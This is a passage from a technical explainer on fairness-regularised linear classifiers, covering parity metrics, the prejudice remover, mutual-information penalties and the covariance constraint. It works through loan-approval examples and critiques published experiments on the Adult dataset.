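# Fairness-regularised logistic regression and linear classifiers: how the baselines work and how they compare

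## Logistic regression, group parity and the idea of a fairness penalty

A fairness-regularised classifier learns from past cases to make yes-or-no predictions, such as whether an applicant will repay a loan, under a training rule that rewards accuracy and discourages unequal treatment of demographic groups. Interest in such models grew after researchers found that ordinary classifiers trained on past decisions reproduce the disparities in those decisions and sometimes widen them. Two designs have become standard baselines, and both build on logistic regression, one of the oldest and simplest classifiers. *Fairness-Aware Classifier with Prejudice Remover Regularizer* (Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues, 2012) introduced the prejudice remover, which adds a measure of dependence between group and prediction to the quantity that training minimises. *Fairness Constraints* (Zafar, Valera and colleagues,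 2017) introduced the covariance constraint, which caps a simple statistical association between group and model output.

### Logistic regression

A binary classifier assigns each case one of two labels. Each person comes with a list of numerical features $x$ (age, years of schooling, hours worked) and, in the training data, a label $y$ that is 1 for the favourable outcome and 0 otherwise. Logistic regression multiplies each feature by a weight, then adds up the products and a constant. The result is a single number, the score:

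$$z = w^\top x + b$$

The score is the model's log-odds, $z = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the predicted probability that $y = 1$. To get the probability back from the score, one applies the sigmoid function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1:

$$p = \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

A score of 0 corresponds to a probability of 0.5, a score of 1 to 0.731 and a score of −1 to 0.269. The usual decision rule accepts everyone whose score exceeds a threshold of 0, though a lender who worries more about defaults than lost customers may choose a higher threshold.

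The standard way to train the model is to choose the weights that minimise the log loss, summed over the training cases. The loss for each case is $-\ln p$ if its label is 1 and $-\ln(1-p)$ if its label is 0. For a person with a score of 1, the loss is 0.313 if the label is 1 and 1.313 if it is 0. Most implementations add an L2 penalty, $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$, which discourages large weights and keeps the model from fitting quirks of the training sample. A fairness penalty is also a term added to the loss, but it has a different purpose.

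### Eight applicants

Suppose eight people apply for a loan, four from group A and four from group B. The group is the sensitive attribute, $s$. A trained model produced the scores below, and the label records who would actually repay.

| Applicant | Score | Probability | Label | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 2 | 0.881 | 1 | accept |
| A2 | 1 | 0.731 | 1 | accept |
| A3 | 1 | 0.731 | 0 | accept |
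| A4 | −1 | 0.269 | 0 | reject |
| B1 | 1 | 0.731 | 1 | accept |
| B2 | −1 | 0.269 | 1 | reject |
| B3 | −1 | 0.269 | 0 | reject |
| B4 | −2 | 0.119 | 0 | reject |

The model makes two mistakes, A3 and B2, so its accuracy is 75% overall and within each group. Accuracy therefore doesn't show how the groups differ. In group A, the model approves a loan for someone who will default, while in group B it refuses one to someone who would have repaid.

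### Measures of parity

The selection rate of a group is the share of its members who receive the positive decision $\hat y = 1$. Here it is 3/4 for A and 1/4 for B. Demographic parity requires the two rates to be equal, and the demographic parity gap measures the shortfall:

$$\text{gap} = P(\hat y = 1 \mid s = A) - P(\hat y = 1 \mid s = B) = 0.75 - 0.25 = 0.5$$

Older papers call this difference the Calders-Verwer score. The p%-rule compares the same two rates as a ratio. In the form that Zafar and colleagues use, a classifier satisfies it if

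$$\min\left(\frac{P(\hat y = 1 \mid s = A)}{P(\hat y = 1 \mid s = B)},\ \frac{P(\hat y = 1 \mid s = B)}{P(\hat y = 1 \mid s = A)}\right) \ge \frac{p}{100}$$

The eight applicants reach only 33%. The usual target of 80% comes from US employment guidelines in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), under which a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. The legal basis for that target weakened in December 2026, when the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission approved a final rule rescinding the guidelines, according to SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026). Fairness research still uses 80% as a convention.

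Neither measure looks at the labels. Equalised odds does: Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, define it as equality of both the true positive rate and the false positive rate across groups,

$$P(\hat y = 1 \mid s = A, y = k) = P(\hat y = 1 \mid s = B, y = k), \quad k \in \{0, 1\}$$

Their weaker criterion, equal opportunity, requires this only for $k = 1$, the people who deserve the favourable outcome. In the example, group A has a true positive rate of 1 (both good payers get loans) and a false positive rate of 1/2. Group B's rates are 1/2 and 0. Each gap is 0.5, so the model fails both equal opportunity and equalised odds.

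Hardt and colleagues repeat two objections to demographic parity that Dwork and colleagues had raised earlier. It permits careless selection in one group: a lender who accepted A1, A2, B3 and B4 would have equal selection rates and a gap of zero, while lending to two good payers from A and two defaulters from B. It can also forbid accuracy. Where the groups differ in how often $y = 1$, even a perfect predictor violates demographic parity, whereas a perfect predictor always satisfies equalised odds. (In the eight-applicant example half of each group repays, so the second objection has no force there.)

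The reply depends on where the labels come from. If $y$ records past human decisions that disfavoured a group, measuring error rates against $y$ means counting those biased decisions as correct. Zafar and colleagues recommend selection-rate measures in that case, but consider them rather misleading when one can tell whether a past decision was right. Loan repayment is a fairly reliable label and a manager's hiring record is much less reliable, but the dataset itself seldom shows which kind it contains.

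### Why deleting the sensitive attribute is not enough

Withholding $s$ from the model makes it group-blind. This avoids what US law calls disparate treatment, meaning decisions based on the sensitive attribute itself. It does little about disparate impact, meaning outcomes that fall unequally on groups, because other features carry the same information. Home address, for example, can indicate race. Hardt and colleagues call such features redundant encodings.

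Kamishima and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with a small model in which a single feature $x$ drives both the label and the sensitive attribute, so that $y = x + \varepsilon_y$ and $s = x + \varepsilon_s$, with independent noise terms. Once $x$ is known, $s$ adds nothing to the prediction of $y$, so the best predictor ignores $s$. Its predictions are still correlated with $s$, and strongly so if the noise is small.

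Calders and Verwer measured the effect on real data in *Three naive Bayes approaches for discrimination-free classification* (2010). They used the Adult dataset, a set of US census records that circulates in several versions, to predict whether a person earns more than 50,000 dollars a year. According to Kamishima and colleagues, about 30% of the men and 11% of the women in the data had high incomes, a gap of 0.19. Calders and Verwer trained naive Bayes, a probabilistic classifier that treats features as independent within each class, and its predictions had a gap of 0.34. When they removed sex from the training data and retrained, the gap was 0.28, still about 1.5 times the gap in the data.

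Kamishima and colleagues attribute the widening to learning algorithms favouring simple patterns. High-earning women are rare in the data, and a model that smooths over rare combinations misses them. Naive Bayes probably adds to the problem, since it counts correlated features such as marital status and household role as separate pieces of evidence. The 0.34 gap is therefore a poor guide to what other classifiers do. For *FFB*, a benchmark of fairness methods, Han, Chi and colleagues (2023) trained a model for accuracy alone on Adult's non-sensitive features and found an average gap between men and women of 0.167 over ten runs, slightly below the disparity Calders and Verwer started from.

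### The penalised objective and its constrained twin

If withholding information does not close the gap, one can instead change what training optimises. The general form, which Kamishima and colleagues wrote down for logistic regression, is

$$\min_w\ \sum_i \ell(w; x_i, y_i) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2 + \eta\, R(w)$$

Here $\ell$ is the log loss and $R(w)$ is the fairness penalty, which grows with the disparity between groups. The penalty weight $\eta$ sets how strongly disparity counts against accuracy. Setting $\eta = 0$ gives the unconstrained model. As $\eta$ grows, the trained model fits the labels less closely but has a smaller $R$. When $\eta$ is very large, training may produce a model that gives everyone the same score, which satisfies every parity measure defined above but is useless.

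The constrained twin sets a limit on disparity and minimises the loss within it:

$$\min_w\ \sum_i \ell(w; x_i, y_i) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad |c(w)| \le \epsilon$$

where $c(w)$ is some measure of the difference between groups and $\epsilon$ the tolerance. The two forms are closely related. Zafar and colleagues point out that one can move the constraint into the objective, where its Lagrange multiplier (the rate at which the loss would fall if the limit were slightly looser) plays the part of the penalty weight. The practical difference is in what the user has to choose. A tolerance is a statement about disparity, while a penalty weight has no natural unit, and one finds a suitable value by training many models.

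Khatti, Robinson and Curtis (2025), in *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates*, compared a fairness penalty with a fairness constraint in experiments. The penalty was the squared difference between the groups' selection rates, and the constraint was a p%-rule. Both used the same smooth approximation of the selection rates. On a dataset of law students, raising the penalty weight did not always reduce the disparity, which they attributed to the optimisation problem becoming harder as the penalty grows. Tightening the constraint reduced disparity steadily, with a milder loss of accuracy. However, the penalty and the constraint used different measures of disparity, and neither measure was convex, which limits how far the result generalises.

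### Step functions, surrogates and convexity

The demographic parity gap would be the natural choice for $R$, but it is hard to use directly because a selection rate is a step function of the weights. A small change in the weights shifts every score slightly, but the rate stays the same until an applicant's score crosses the threshold, and then it jumps.

If training raises all four scores in group B by 0.5, they become 1.5, −0.5, −0.5 and −1.5. B1 is still the only one with a loan, and the gap is still 0.5. If training raises them by slightly more than 1, B2 and B3 both rise above zero, the group's selection rate jumps from 1/4 to 3/4, and the gap disappears. Gradient descent, the usual training algorithm, adjusts the weights by following the slope of the objective. The gap is a step function of the scores, so its slope is zero everywhere except at the jumps, where it is undefined, and it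 gives the algorithm no direction for changing the weights.

Fairness methods therefore optimise a surrogate, a smooth or convex quantity that stands in for the parity measure. One candidate replaces each decision with the predicted probability and compares the group means. For the eight applicants the means are 0.653 and 0.347, a difference of 0.306. Raising group B's scores by 0.5 lifts its mean to 0.439 and shrinks the difference to 0.214, even though the gap in selection rates has not yet narrowed.

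The surrogate and the real gap differ, here by 0.5 − 0.306 = 0.194. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness*, call this difference the surrogate-fairness gap and stress that training does nothing to shrink it, since only the surrogate appears in the objective. If every applicant's probability lies within $\gamma$ of the applicant's 0-or-1 decision, each group mean is off by at most $\gamma$, so the real gap exceeds the surrogate by at most $2\gamma$. Khatti and colleagues print a bound with $\gamma$ in place of $2\gamma$, which is too tight. If everyone in one group has probability 0.9 and everyone in the other 0.1, the surrogate gap is 0.8, $\gamma$ is 0.1 and the real gap is 1. For the eight applicants, $\gamma$ is 0.269 because several probabilities are 0.731 or 0.269, so the guarantee is weak.

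Multiplying the scores by a large constant before applying the sigmoid pushes the probabilities towards 0 and 1 and tightens the bound. Khatti and colleagues tested this by training models to meet various p%-rule targets. Models trained with the plain sigmoid fell well short of the targets, but those trained with scores multiplied by 50 matched them closely. A sigmoid that steep is close to a step function, with almost no slope away from the threshold, so one would expect training to suffer. Khatti and colleagues report no such difficulty with their optimiser, a second-order method more elaborate than gradient descent.

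These sharper surrogates are not convex. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph. Log loss with an L2 penalty is convex in the weights, so if gradient descent settles on a set of weights, no other weights give a lower value. Adding a convex fairness penalty preserves this property. The penalised and constrained forms then also produce the same set of models as their settings vary, so the erratic behaviour that Khatti and colleagues saw with penalties is not a defect of penalties in general. Neither the p%-rule nor the difference in mean probabilities is convex in the weights. The covariance constraint is convex because it uses raw scores, which are linear in the weights, but this also makes it follow the actual decisions less closely.

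The Pareto frontier is the set of models for which no other model is both more accurate and fairer. Training at many penalty weights or tolerances gives a curve of models that approximates it. Because their optimisation problem is convex, Zafar and colleagues can show that their constrained models are Pareto optimal in log loss and covariance, the two quantities in the problem. The guarantee does not extend to accuracy and the demographic parity gap, which published comparisons usually plot.

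### Before, during and after training

Penalties and constraints act during training, which is one of three points at which a fairness method can intervene. Preprocessing changes the data before training by altering labels, reweighting records or mapping the features to a new representation that contains less information about $s$. Any learner can then use the result. Zafar and colleagues object that this treats the learner as a black box, so the loss of accuracy is hard to predict.

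Postprocessing changes a trained model's decisions without changing the model, usually by setting a separate threshold for each group. Hardt and colleagues favour it because it requires no change to an existing training pipeline. Setting the thresholds requires only the joint distribution of score, label and group. For the eight applicants, a threshold just under −1 for group B would bring its selection rate to 3/4. The lender must then know each applicant's group when making a decision, which makes the procedure group-aware. A training-time method needs $s$ only for the training records and can yield a group-blind model, as the covariance constraint does. Where the law forbids disparate treatment, this difference may decide which method to use, regardless of accuracy.

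### What a baseline is for

Accuracy and parity figures mean little in isolation, so experiments report them next to those of a baseline, a reference method that every reader understands. An unconstrained model shows how much disparity there was to remove and how much accuracy there was to lose. *De-biasing Classifiers with Themis-ml*, from the fairness conference FAccT, starts with logistic regression on all features, then drops the protected attributes, then applies a fairness method. In the benchmark by Han and colleagues, the unconstrained model on Adult has an accuracy of 85.4% and a p%-rule value of 32.5% with respect to sex. If a new method reaches 80% on the p%-rule, its accuracy must also be reported and compared with 85.4%.

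Simple fairness methods serve as a second kind of baseline. If a complex neural method cannot outperform a penalised logistic regression at the same level of parity, its added complexity has no benefit. This comparison is reliable only if the simple method is well implemented and tuned, and if the penalty works as its formula suggests.

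## The prejudice remover: penalising mutual information

The prejudice remover is a logistic regression with a fairness penalty that measures how much knowing a person's group helps to predict the model's output. Kamishima and colleagues presented a first version in a 2011 workshop paper and published the standard version in 2012. Many later comparisons rely on their code. The fairness toolkit AIF360, for example, contains a modified copy of it.

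### Three kinds of prejudice

Kamishima and colleagues use "prejudice" for a statistical dependence between the sensitive attribute $s$ and other variables. Direct prejudice means that the model uses $s$ as an input, and deleting $s$ removes it. Indirect prejudice means that the predictions depend statistically on $s$. Features that redundantly encode $s$, such as home address, produce it even in a group-blind model. Latent prejudice is a dependence between $s$ and the other features, which can exist even if the predictions are independent of $s$.

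In Kamishima and colleagues' example of latent prejudice, the label is $u$ plus noise and the sensitive attribute $s$ is $v$ plus noise, where $u$ and $v$ are independent. The model's only feature is $x = u + v$, so $x$ carries information about $s$ even though the label and $s$ are independent. They mistakenly add that the label and $s$ are also independent given $x$. Once $x$ is known, a high $v$ implies a low $u$, so $s$ helps predict the label.

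Kamishima and colleagues also describe two sources of unfairness besides prejudice. Underestimation occurs when a model trained on a finite sample produces more disparity than the sample contains. Negative legacy is unfair sampling or labelling in the data, as when a bank has refused minority applicants without assessing them. The prejudice remover targets only indirect prejudice. They reason that few laws require removing latent prejudice, and that negative legacy is hard to correct without some extra, fairly labelled data.

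### The prejudice index

Their measure of indirect prejudice is the mutual information between prediction and group, which they call the prejudice index:

$$\mathrm{PI} = \sum_{y,s} \hat P(y,s)\,\ln\frac{\hat P(y,s)}{\hat P(y)\,\hat P(s)}$$

Here $\hat P(y,s)$ is the model's estimate of the share of people who belong to group $s$ and receive prediction $y$. If prediction and group are independent, this share equals $\hat P(y)\hat P(s)$ for every $y$ and $s$, so every logarithm is zero and the index is zero. Otherwise the index is positive. It is measured in nats, the natural-logarithm counterpart of bits.

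For the eight applicants of the previous section, the mean predicted probability is 0.653 in group A and 0.347 in group B, and each group makes up half of the total. The model therefore assigns a share of 0.326 to accepted members of A and 0.174 to rejected members of A, where independence would give 0.25 for each. Group B has the same two numbers in reverse. The index is

$$2\left(0.326 \ln\frac{0.326}{0.25} + 0.174 \ln\frac{0.174}{0.25}\right) \approx 0.048 \text{ nats per person},$$

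or 0.38 summed over all eight. With two equal groups, the largest possible value is $\ln 2 = 0.693$ per person, which would mean that the prediction reveals the group completely.

Kamishima and colleagues report a normalised version of the index in their experiments. They divide the index by the geometric mean of the entropies of the predictions and the groups, so that it lies between 0 and 1. For the eight applicants, the normalised index is 0.069.

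### The training objective

The model has a separate weight vector for each group. A person in group A receives the score $w_A^\top x$ and a person in group B the score $w_B^\top x$, with the constant term included in the weights. Without the fairness penalty, these are two unrelated logistic regressions, each fitted to its own group's records.

The prejudice remover is therefore group-aware. By the definitions above, it reduces indirect prejudice using a model that has direct prejudice, so a lender who must avoid disparate treatment could not use it in this form.

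Computing the index requires the probability of acceptance within each group, $\hat P(y \mid s)$. In principle this is an integral of the model's prediction over every combination of features in the population. Kamishima and colleagues replace the integral with the mean prediction over the group's training records. In 2011 they had tried a shortcut that needed less computation, evaluating the model once at the group's average feature vector. The approximation was poor because the prediction at the average feature vector can differ from the average prediction. For example, if four people have scores of 4, −1, −1 and −1, their average feature vector has a score of 0.25 and a probability of 0.562, but their average probability is only 0.447.

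With group means in place, the penalty over the training data is

$$R(w) = \sum_i \sum_{y \in \{0,1\}} P(y \mid x_i, s_i)\,\ln\frac{\hat P(y \mid s_i)}{\hat P(y)}$$

and the full objective is

$$\min_{w_A, w_B}\ -\sum_i \ln P(y_i \mid x_i, s_i) + \eta R(w) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\left(\lVert w_A\rVert^2 + \lVert w_B\rVert^2\right)$$

The first sum in the objective needs a minus sign. Equation 7 of the paper, which gives the general form, has it, but equation 12, which inserts the logistic model, omits it. Minimising equation 12 as printed would favour models that get labels wrong. The accuracies in the experiments show that the omission is a misprint.

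For the eight applicants, the log loss totals 4.13 and the penalty 0.38. At $\eta = 1$ the penalty is less than a tenth of the loss, which helps explain why the experiments use values of $\eta$ from 5 to 30.

Differentiating $R$ with respect to one person's predicted probability gives a simple result:

$$\frac{\partial R}{\partial p_i} = \ln\frac{\bar p_{s_i}}{1 - \bar p_{s_i}} - \ln\frac{\bar p}{1 - \bar p}$$

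where $\bar p_{s_i}$ is the mean probability in the person's group and $\bar p$ the overall mean. Everyone in a group has the same slope: 0.632 for the members of A and −0.632 for the members of B. Training lowers the probabilities in A and raises those in B, regardless of who deserves a loan. In terms of scores, the slope is multiplied by $p_i(1-p_i)$, so the pressure is strongest on people near the threshold. For applicant A2, a good payer with a probability of 0.731, the log loss pushes the score up with a force of 0.269 and the penalty pushes it down with a force of $0.124\eta$. The penalty outweighs the label once $\eta$ exceeds about 2.2.

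### Fitting and local minima

Kamishima and colleagues start with an ordinary logistic regression for each group. They then minimise the objective with a conjugate gradient method, which sets each new direction using the current slope and earlier steps.

The objective is not convex, because the means of sigmoid outputs are not convex in the weights. The model can also make the penalty small in several ways: by raising group B's probabilities, lowering group A's, or giving everyone nearly the same probability. The algorithm may therefore settle in a local minimum, a point that is better than its surroundings but not the best available. Kamishima and colleagues acknowledge that this happens occasionally and say they plan to try other measures of independence. When $\eta$ is large, the objective tends to favour the trivial solution of rejecting everyone, especially if most people in the data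 have the unfavourable label.

### The Adult experiment

The original experiment used the 16,281 records in the test file of the Adult dataset, with sex as the sensitive attribute. Kamishima and colleagues converted the 13 other features into categories, fixed $\lambda$ at 1 and averaged the results over five-fold cross-validation, in which each fifth of the data serves once as the test set.

The main comparison was with the two-naive-Bayes classifier, the best method from the earlier paper by Calders and Verwer. It fits a separate naive Bayes model to each group, then adjusts the frequency of high incomes within each group in small steps until the gap in the classifier's decisions is near zero. Each step raises the frequency for women if too few people receive the favourable prediction, and otherwise lowers the frequency for men.

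| Method | Accuracy | Demographic parity gap | Normalised prejudice index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression with sex | 0.851 | 0.189 | 0.052 |
| Logistic regression without sex | 0.850 | 0.184 | 0.049 |
| Prejudice remover, η = 5 | 0.842 | 0.143 | 0.042 |
| Prejudice remover, η = 15 | 0.801 | 0.050 | 0.024 |
| Prejudice remover, η = 30 | 0.769 | 0.010 | 0.017 |
| Naive Bayes with sex | 0.822 | 0.332 | 0.112 |
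| Naive Bayes without sex | 0.826 | 0.267 | 0.072 |
| Two-naive-Bayes | 0.813 | −0.002 | 0.000004 |

The penalty reduces the gap, and a larger $\eta$ reduces it further. At $\eta = 30$ the prejudice remover nearly closes the gap, but it loses almost all of its ability to identify high earners. Its accuracy is 76.9%, while predicting a low income for everyone would be right about 76% of the time because high earners are a minority in these data.

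Two-naive-Bayes is more accurate and closer to parity than the prejudice remover at $\eta = 15$ and $\eta = 30$. The prejudice remover is more accurate than two-naive-Bayes only with the mild penalty of $\eta = 5$, which leaves three quarters of the gap in place. Kamishima and colleagues also divided the prejudice index by the mutual information between the predictions and the true labels, so a lower ratio is better. The ratio was 0.210 for plain logistic regression, 0.162 at $\eta = 15$ and 0.394 at $\eta = 30$, against 0.00002 for two-naive-Bayes. They concede that their method removes prejudice less efficiently than two-naive-Bayes.

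### The synthetic experiment

Their case for the prejudice remover is instead based on how it achieves parity. They argue that two-naive-Bayes raises everyone in the disadvantaged group equally, whereas the prejudice remover learns to ignore the features that depend on the group. In credit scoring, it could then account for differences in individuals' ability to repay.

To support this, they generated 20,000 artificial records. Each has a noise value $\varepsilon$ drawn from a standard normal distribution and a randomly assigned group, 0 or 1. The first feature is $x_a = \varepsilon$, and the second is $x_b = \varepsilon + 1$ in group 1 and $\varepsilon - 1$ in group 0. The label is 1 if $x_a + x_b \ge 0$. Both features are equally useful for predicting the label, but only $x_b$ depends on the group. The fitted weights were as follows.

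| Setting | Group | Weight on $x_a$ | Weight on $x_b$ | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| η = 0 | 0 | 11.3 | 11.3 | −0.03 |
| η = 0 | 1 | 11.3 | 11.4 | 0.06 |
| η = 150 | 0 | 55.3 | −53.0 | −53.6 |
| η = 150 | 1 | 56.1 | −54.1 | 53.6 |

Kamishima and colleagues point out that at $\eta = 150$ the weights on $x_b$ are smaller in absolute value than those on $x_a$, and conclude that the method tries to ignore the group-linked feature. But a weight of −53 beside one of 55 hardly ignores anything. Substituting the definitions of the features gives the scores directly:

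$$\text{group 0: } 55.3\varepsilon - 53.0(\varepsilon - 1) - 53.6 = 2.3\varepsilon - 0.6$$

$$\text{group 1: } 56.1\varepsilon - 54.1(\varepsilon + 1) + 53.6 = 2.0\varepsilon - 0.5$$

The two groups end up with almost the same function of $\varepsilon$. The weight on $x_b$ moves the groups about 107 points apart, and the group-specific intercepts, which differ by 107.2, move them back together. The model therefore achieves parity through a uniform shift of the kind that Kamishima and colleagues attribute to two-naive-Bayes.

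This calculation assumes that both features share one noise value, as the paper's formulas suggest. If each feature had its own noise value, a model with these weights would be right about half the time. With a shared value, both groups have a cutoff near $\varepsilon = 0.26$, and the accuracy is about 81%. The published accuracy curves are plotted on a scale from 0.80 to 1.00, which fits a shared value.

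The shared draw also means the experiment could not have tested the explanation. Within each group, $x_b$ is just $x_a$ plus a constant, so the two features carry the same information and many combinations of weights produce the same scores. For group 0, weights of 1.15 on each feature and a constant of 0.55 would also give $2.3\varepsilon - 0.6$, with an L2 penalty thousands of times smaller. The optimiser had therefore stopped well short of the minimum of its objective.

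### Equal probabilities, unequal decisions

The penalty has a more basic weakness, which does not depend on the optimiser. Suppose that the eight applicants had these probabilities instead:

| Group | Probabilities | Mean | Accepted at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.5 | 3 of 4 |
| B | 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.8 | 0.5 | 1 of 4 |

The group means are equal, so the prejudice index is exactly zero and the penalty has no effect at any value of $\eta$. Yet applying a threshold to the probabilities still gives selection rates of 3/4 and 1/4, as in the original example, and the mutual information computed from those decisions is 0.131 nats per person. The penalty would be accurate for a lender who accepted each applicant by lottery, with the predicted probability as the chance of winning, because each group would then receive two loans on average.

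Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues (2017) centred their analysis on this distinction in *Model-based and actual independence for fairness-aware classification*. Model-based independence means that the groups have equal outcomes when labels are drawn from the model's probabilities, while actual independence means that they have equal outcomes after the decision rule has turned those probabilities into labels. Kamishima and colleagues suggested that two-naive-Bayes had done so well because its adjustment loop checks the gap in actual decisions.

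To fix the prejudice remover, they computed the mutual information from the decisions. This makes the penalty a step function of the weights, so they replaced conjugate gradients with Powell's method, which needs only the value of the objective. They compared the two versions on 15,696 Adult records and on 60,420 records from a Dutch census, where the task was predicting whether a person has a high-income profession. Sex was the sensitive attribute in both datasets. The penalty weight was 30 for the original version and 10,000 for the new one.

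The comparison also included a method that fits a logistic regression to each group and then adds a constant to each group's scores so that the selection rates match. This is equivalent to setting a separate threshold for each group.

| Method | Adult accuracy | Adult gap | Adult share selected | Dutch accuracy | Dutch gap | Dutch share selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression without sex | 0.862 | 0.172 | 0.185 | 0.819 | 0.171 | 0.422 |
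| Prejudice remover, original | 0.814 | 0.056 | 0.050 | 0.790 | 0.161 | 0.320 |
| Prejudice remover, on decisions | 0.828 | 0.008 | 0.241 | 0.716 | 0.001 | 0.635 |
| Two-naive-Bayes | 0.825 | 0.000 | 0.234 | 0.757 | −0.003 | 0.474 |
| Logistic regression, group constants | 0.840 | 0.000 | 0.169 | 0.778 | −0.001 | 0.433 |

On the Dutch data, the original penalty lowered accuracy by almost three points and barely changed the gap. On Adult it cut the gap by two thirds, but mostly by selecting very few people. It selected only 5%, although 23.5% have high incomes. If about a third of the records are women, as in the 2012 data, the model selected roughly 7% of the men and 1% of the women. Plain logistic regression selected about 24% and 7%. The penalty therefore made the result worse by the p%-rule, which fell from about 29% to about 18%. Raising $\eta$ did not help, since above 100 the original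 version put everyone in the same class.

The version that works on decisions brought the gap close to zero on both datasets. Its accuracy on Adult was higher than the original's, but on the Dutch data its accuracy fell to 71.6%, and it selected 63.5% of people when only 47.6% have high-income professions. Powell's method may have found a poor solution on the Dutch data, because logistic regression with group constants reached the same parity with an accuracy of 77.8%. The simpler method was also more accurate on Adult.

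The results also differ from those of 2012, which is a reason to be careful with published scores. At $\eta = 30$, the original prejudice remover had an accuracy of 0.769 and a gap of 0.010 in the first experiment on Adult, but 0.814 and 0.056 in the second. The two studies prepared the data differently, with 13 non-sensitive features in one and 12 in the other, and local minima could also explain some of the difference.

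Kamishima and colleagues then ran a better-designed synthetic experiment. They gave each artificial person 20 binary features. Eighteen determined a fair label, the other two determined the group, and all 20 together determined an unfair label. They trained the methods only on the unfair labels, then tested how well the methods predicted the fair ones. A method that learned to ignore group-linked features would have an advantage here, because the 18 legitimate features are separate from the two that carry the bias.

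Averaged over 100 pairs of training and test sets, plain logistic regression matched the fair labels 89.4% of the time. The original prejudice remover reached 92.0% and the version based on decisions 90.6%. Logistic regression with group constants, which does not reduce the weight of any feature, reached 92.2% and had a smaller gap than either version of the remover. Two-naive-Bayes did best, with 93.2%. The remover recovered some of the fair labels that plain logistic regression missed, but shifting whole groups worked at least as well.

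### Extensions to regression

The prejudice index is easy to compute for yes-or-no predictions because it requires only a handful of averages. If a model predicts a number, such as an insurance premium, mutual information becomes an integral over probability densities, which is expensive to estimate at every step of training. Steinberg, Reid and colleagues (2020), in *Fast Fair Regression via Efficient Approximations of Mutual Information*, avoid the densities by turning the problem around. They train a small classifier to guess a person's group from the model's output $z$, and use

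$$I(z; s) \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \ln\frac{\rho(s_i \mid z_i)}{n_{s_i}/n}$$

where $\rho(s_i \mid z_i)$ is the probability that the classifier assigns to the person's actual group and $n_{s_i}/n$ is that group's share of the data. If the output reveals nothing about the group, the classifier can do no better than the group's share, and every logarithm is zero.

The formula also works for the scores of the eight applicants, four from each group. A score of 2 or −2 reveals the applicant's group with certainty, while a score of 1 or −1 makes one group twice as likely as the other. The mutual information between exact score and group is 0.216 nats, compared with 0.131 for the decisions and 0.048 for the original index. A penalty on this quantity is stricter because it is zero only when the groups' whole score distributions match.

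The small classifier must be refitted each time the main model changes. Steinberg and colleagues use a least-squares classifier with a closed-form solution, so refitting takes one matrix calculation instead of a second round of optimisation. They also derive versions for separation, the counterpart of equalised odds, and for sufficiency, which requires the true outcome to be independent of the group given the prediction.

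The penalties were tested with linear regression on crime rates in US communities and on the grades of 5,000 law students. With a quadratic classifier, they traded off fit and fairness about as well as earlier convex penalties that compare pairs of people. With a linear classifier, they failed on the crime data because the classifier was too simple to detect the remaining dependence. Training time grew in proportion to the number of records, whereas for the pairwise penalties it grows with the square of that number.

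### Several groups and several classes

Mutual information can be calculated for any number of groups and possible predictions, although the original experiments had only two of each. *MIFair* (Monnier, George and colleagues, 2026) uses this to extend the prejudice remover to combinations of sensitive attributes and to tasks with several classes. Its penalty is the mutual information between the full set of sensitive attributes and a variable the user picks to suit the fairness criterion. Choosing the prediction gives demographic parity, or equal opportunity if the calculation is restricted to people with a true label of 1. Choosing an indicator of whether the prediction is correct gives equal accuracy across groups.

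Monnier and colleagues train a single neural network instead of one logistic regression per group. They estimate the penalty from the network's predicted probabilities on each batch of training data. The estimate is reliable only if every group has enough members in the batch, so for the Adult dataset they used the entire training set of 33,916 records as one batch. The penalty still works on probabilities, so it can miss differences in decisions, as the 2012 version can.

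The Adult records were split by sex, race and relationship status into eight groups, the smallest with about 2% of the records. A penalty weight of about 0.16 was enough to bring every pair of groups within 0.2 of each other in selection rate. Equal opportunity needed a weight of about 13 to meet the same limit, and the results were weaker for non-white groups. This is because only a quarter of the records have a positive label, which leaves little data for the smaller groups. Training for equal accuracy barely narrowed the gaps in selection rate and widened some of the gaps in true positive rate.

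For a multi-class task, they trained an image model to recognise blond, brown or black hair in celebrity photographs. The groups combined sex with whether the person was labelled "chubby". At the strongest setting, the mutual information fell by 96% and accuracy by at most 9.1%.

Monnier and colleagues compared their method, MIFair, with only one other, a penalty based on kernel density estimates, on a version of Adult with 20 groups. They measured disparity by adding up the distances between each group's selection rate and the overall rate. Without a penalty, accuracy was 84.6% and disparity was 1.10. At its strongest setting, MIFair had an accuracy of 78.8% and a disparity of 0.191. The kernel density penalty at half strength had an accuracy of 76.0%, 2.8 points lower, and a disparity of 0.021, about a ninth as large.

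They conclude that MIFair is substantially more accurate, but this rests largely on the rival's results at stronger settings, where its accuracy dropped to 67.6% and 60.2%. Predicting a low income for everyone would be about 75% accurate, so the rival had probably not trained properly at those settings. The published mutual information of 0.32 for the rival at half strength is also wrong, because the disparity of 0.021 implies selection rates too similar to produce it.

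## Limiting the covariance between group and score

The prejudice remover's objective is not convex, and its separate weights for each group make it group-aware. The covariance constraint avoids both problems. Zafar and colleagues wanted a classifier that was free of both disparate treatment and disparate impact, and as easy to train as ordinary logistic regression. Since selection rates are hard to optimise, they limited a simpler quantity, the covariance between a person's group and score.

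### From covariance to a linear constraint

Covariance measures whether two quantities rise and fall together. Let $s_i$ be 1 for a member of group A and 0 for a member of group B, and let $\bar s$ be the mean of $s$, which is group A's share of the data. For $N$ people with scores $z_i$,

$$\mathrm{Cov} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (s_i - \bar s)\, z_i$$

The textbook formula also subtracts the mean score from each $z_i$. This makes no difference, because the deviations $s_i - \bar s$ add up to zero.

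Four of the eight applicants are in group A, and their scores are 2, 1, 1 and −1, which add up to 3. The scores of the four in group B add up to −3. The group variable deviates from its mean by 0.5 for A and −0.5 for B, so the covariance is $(0.5 \times 3 + 0.5 \times 3)/8 = 0.375$.

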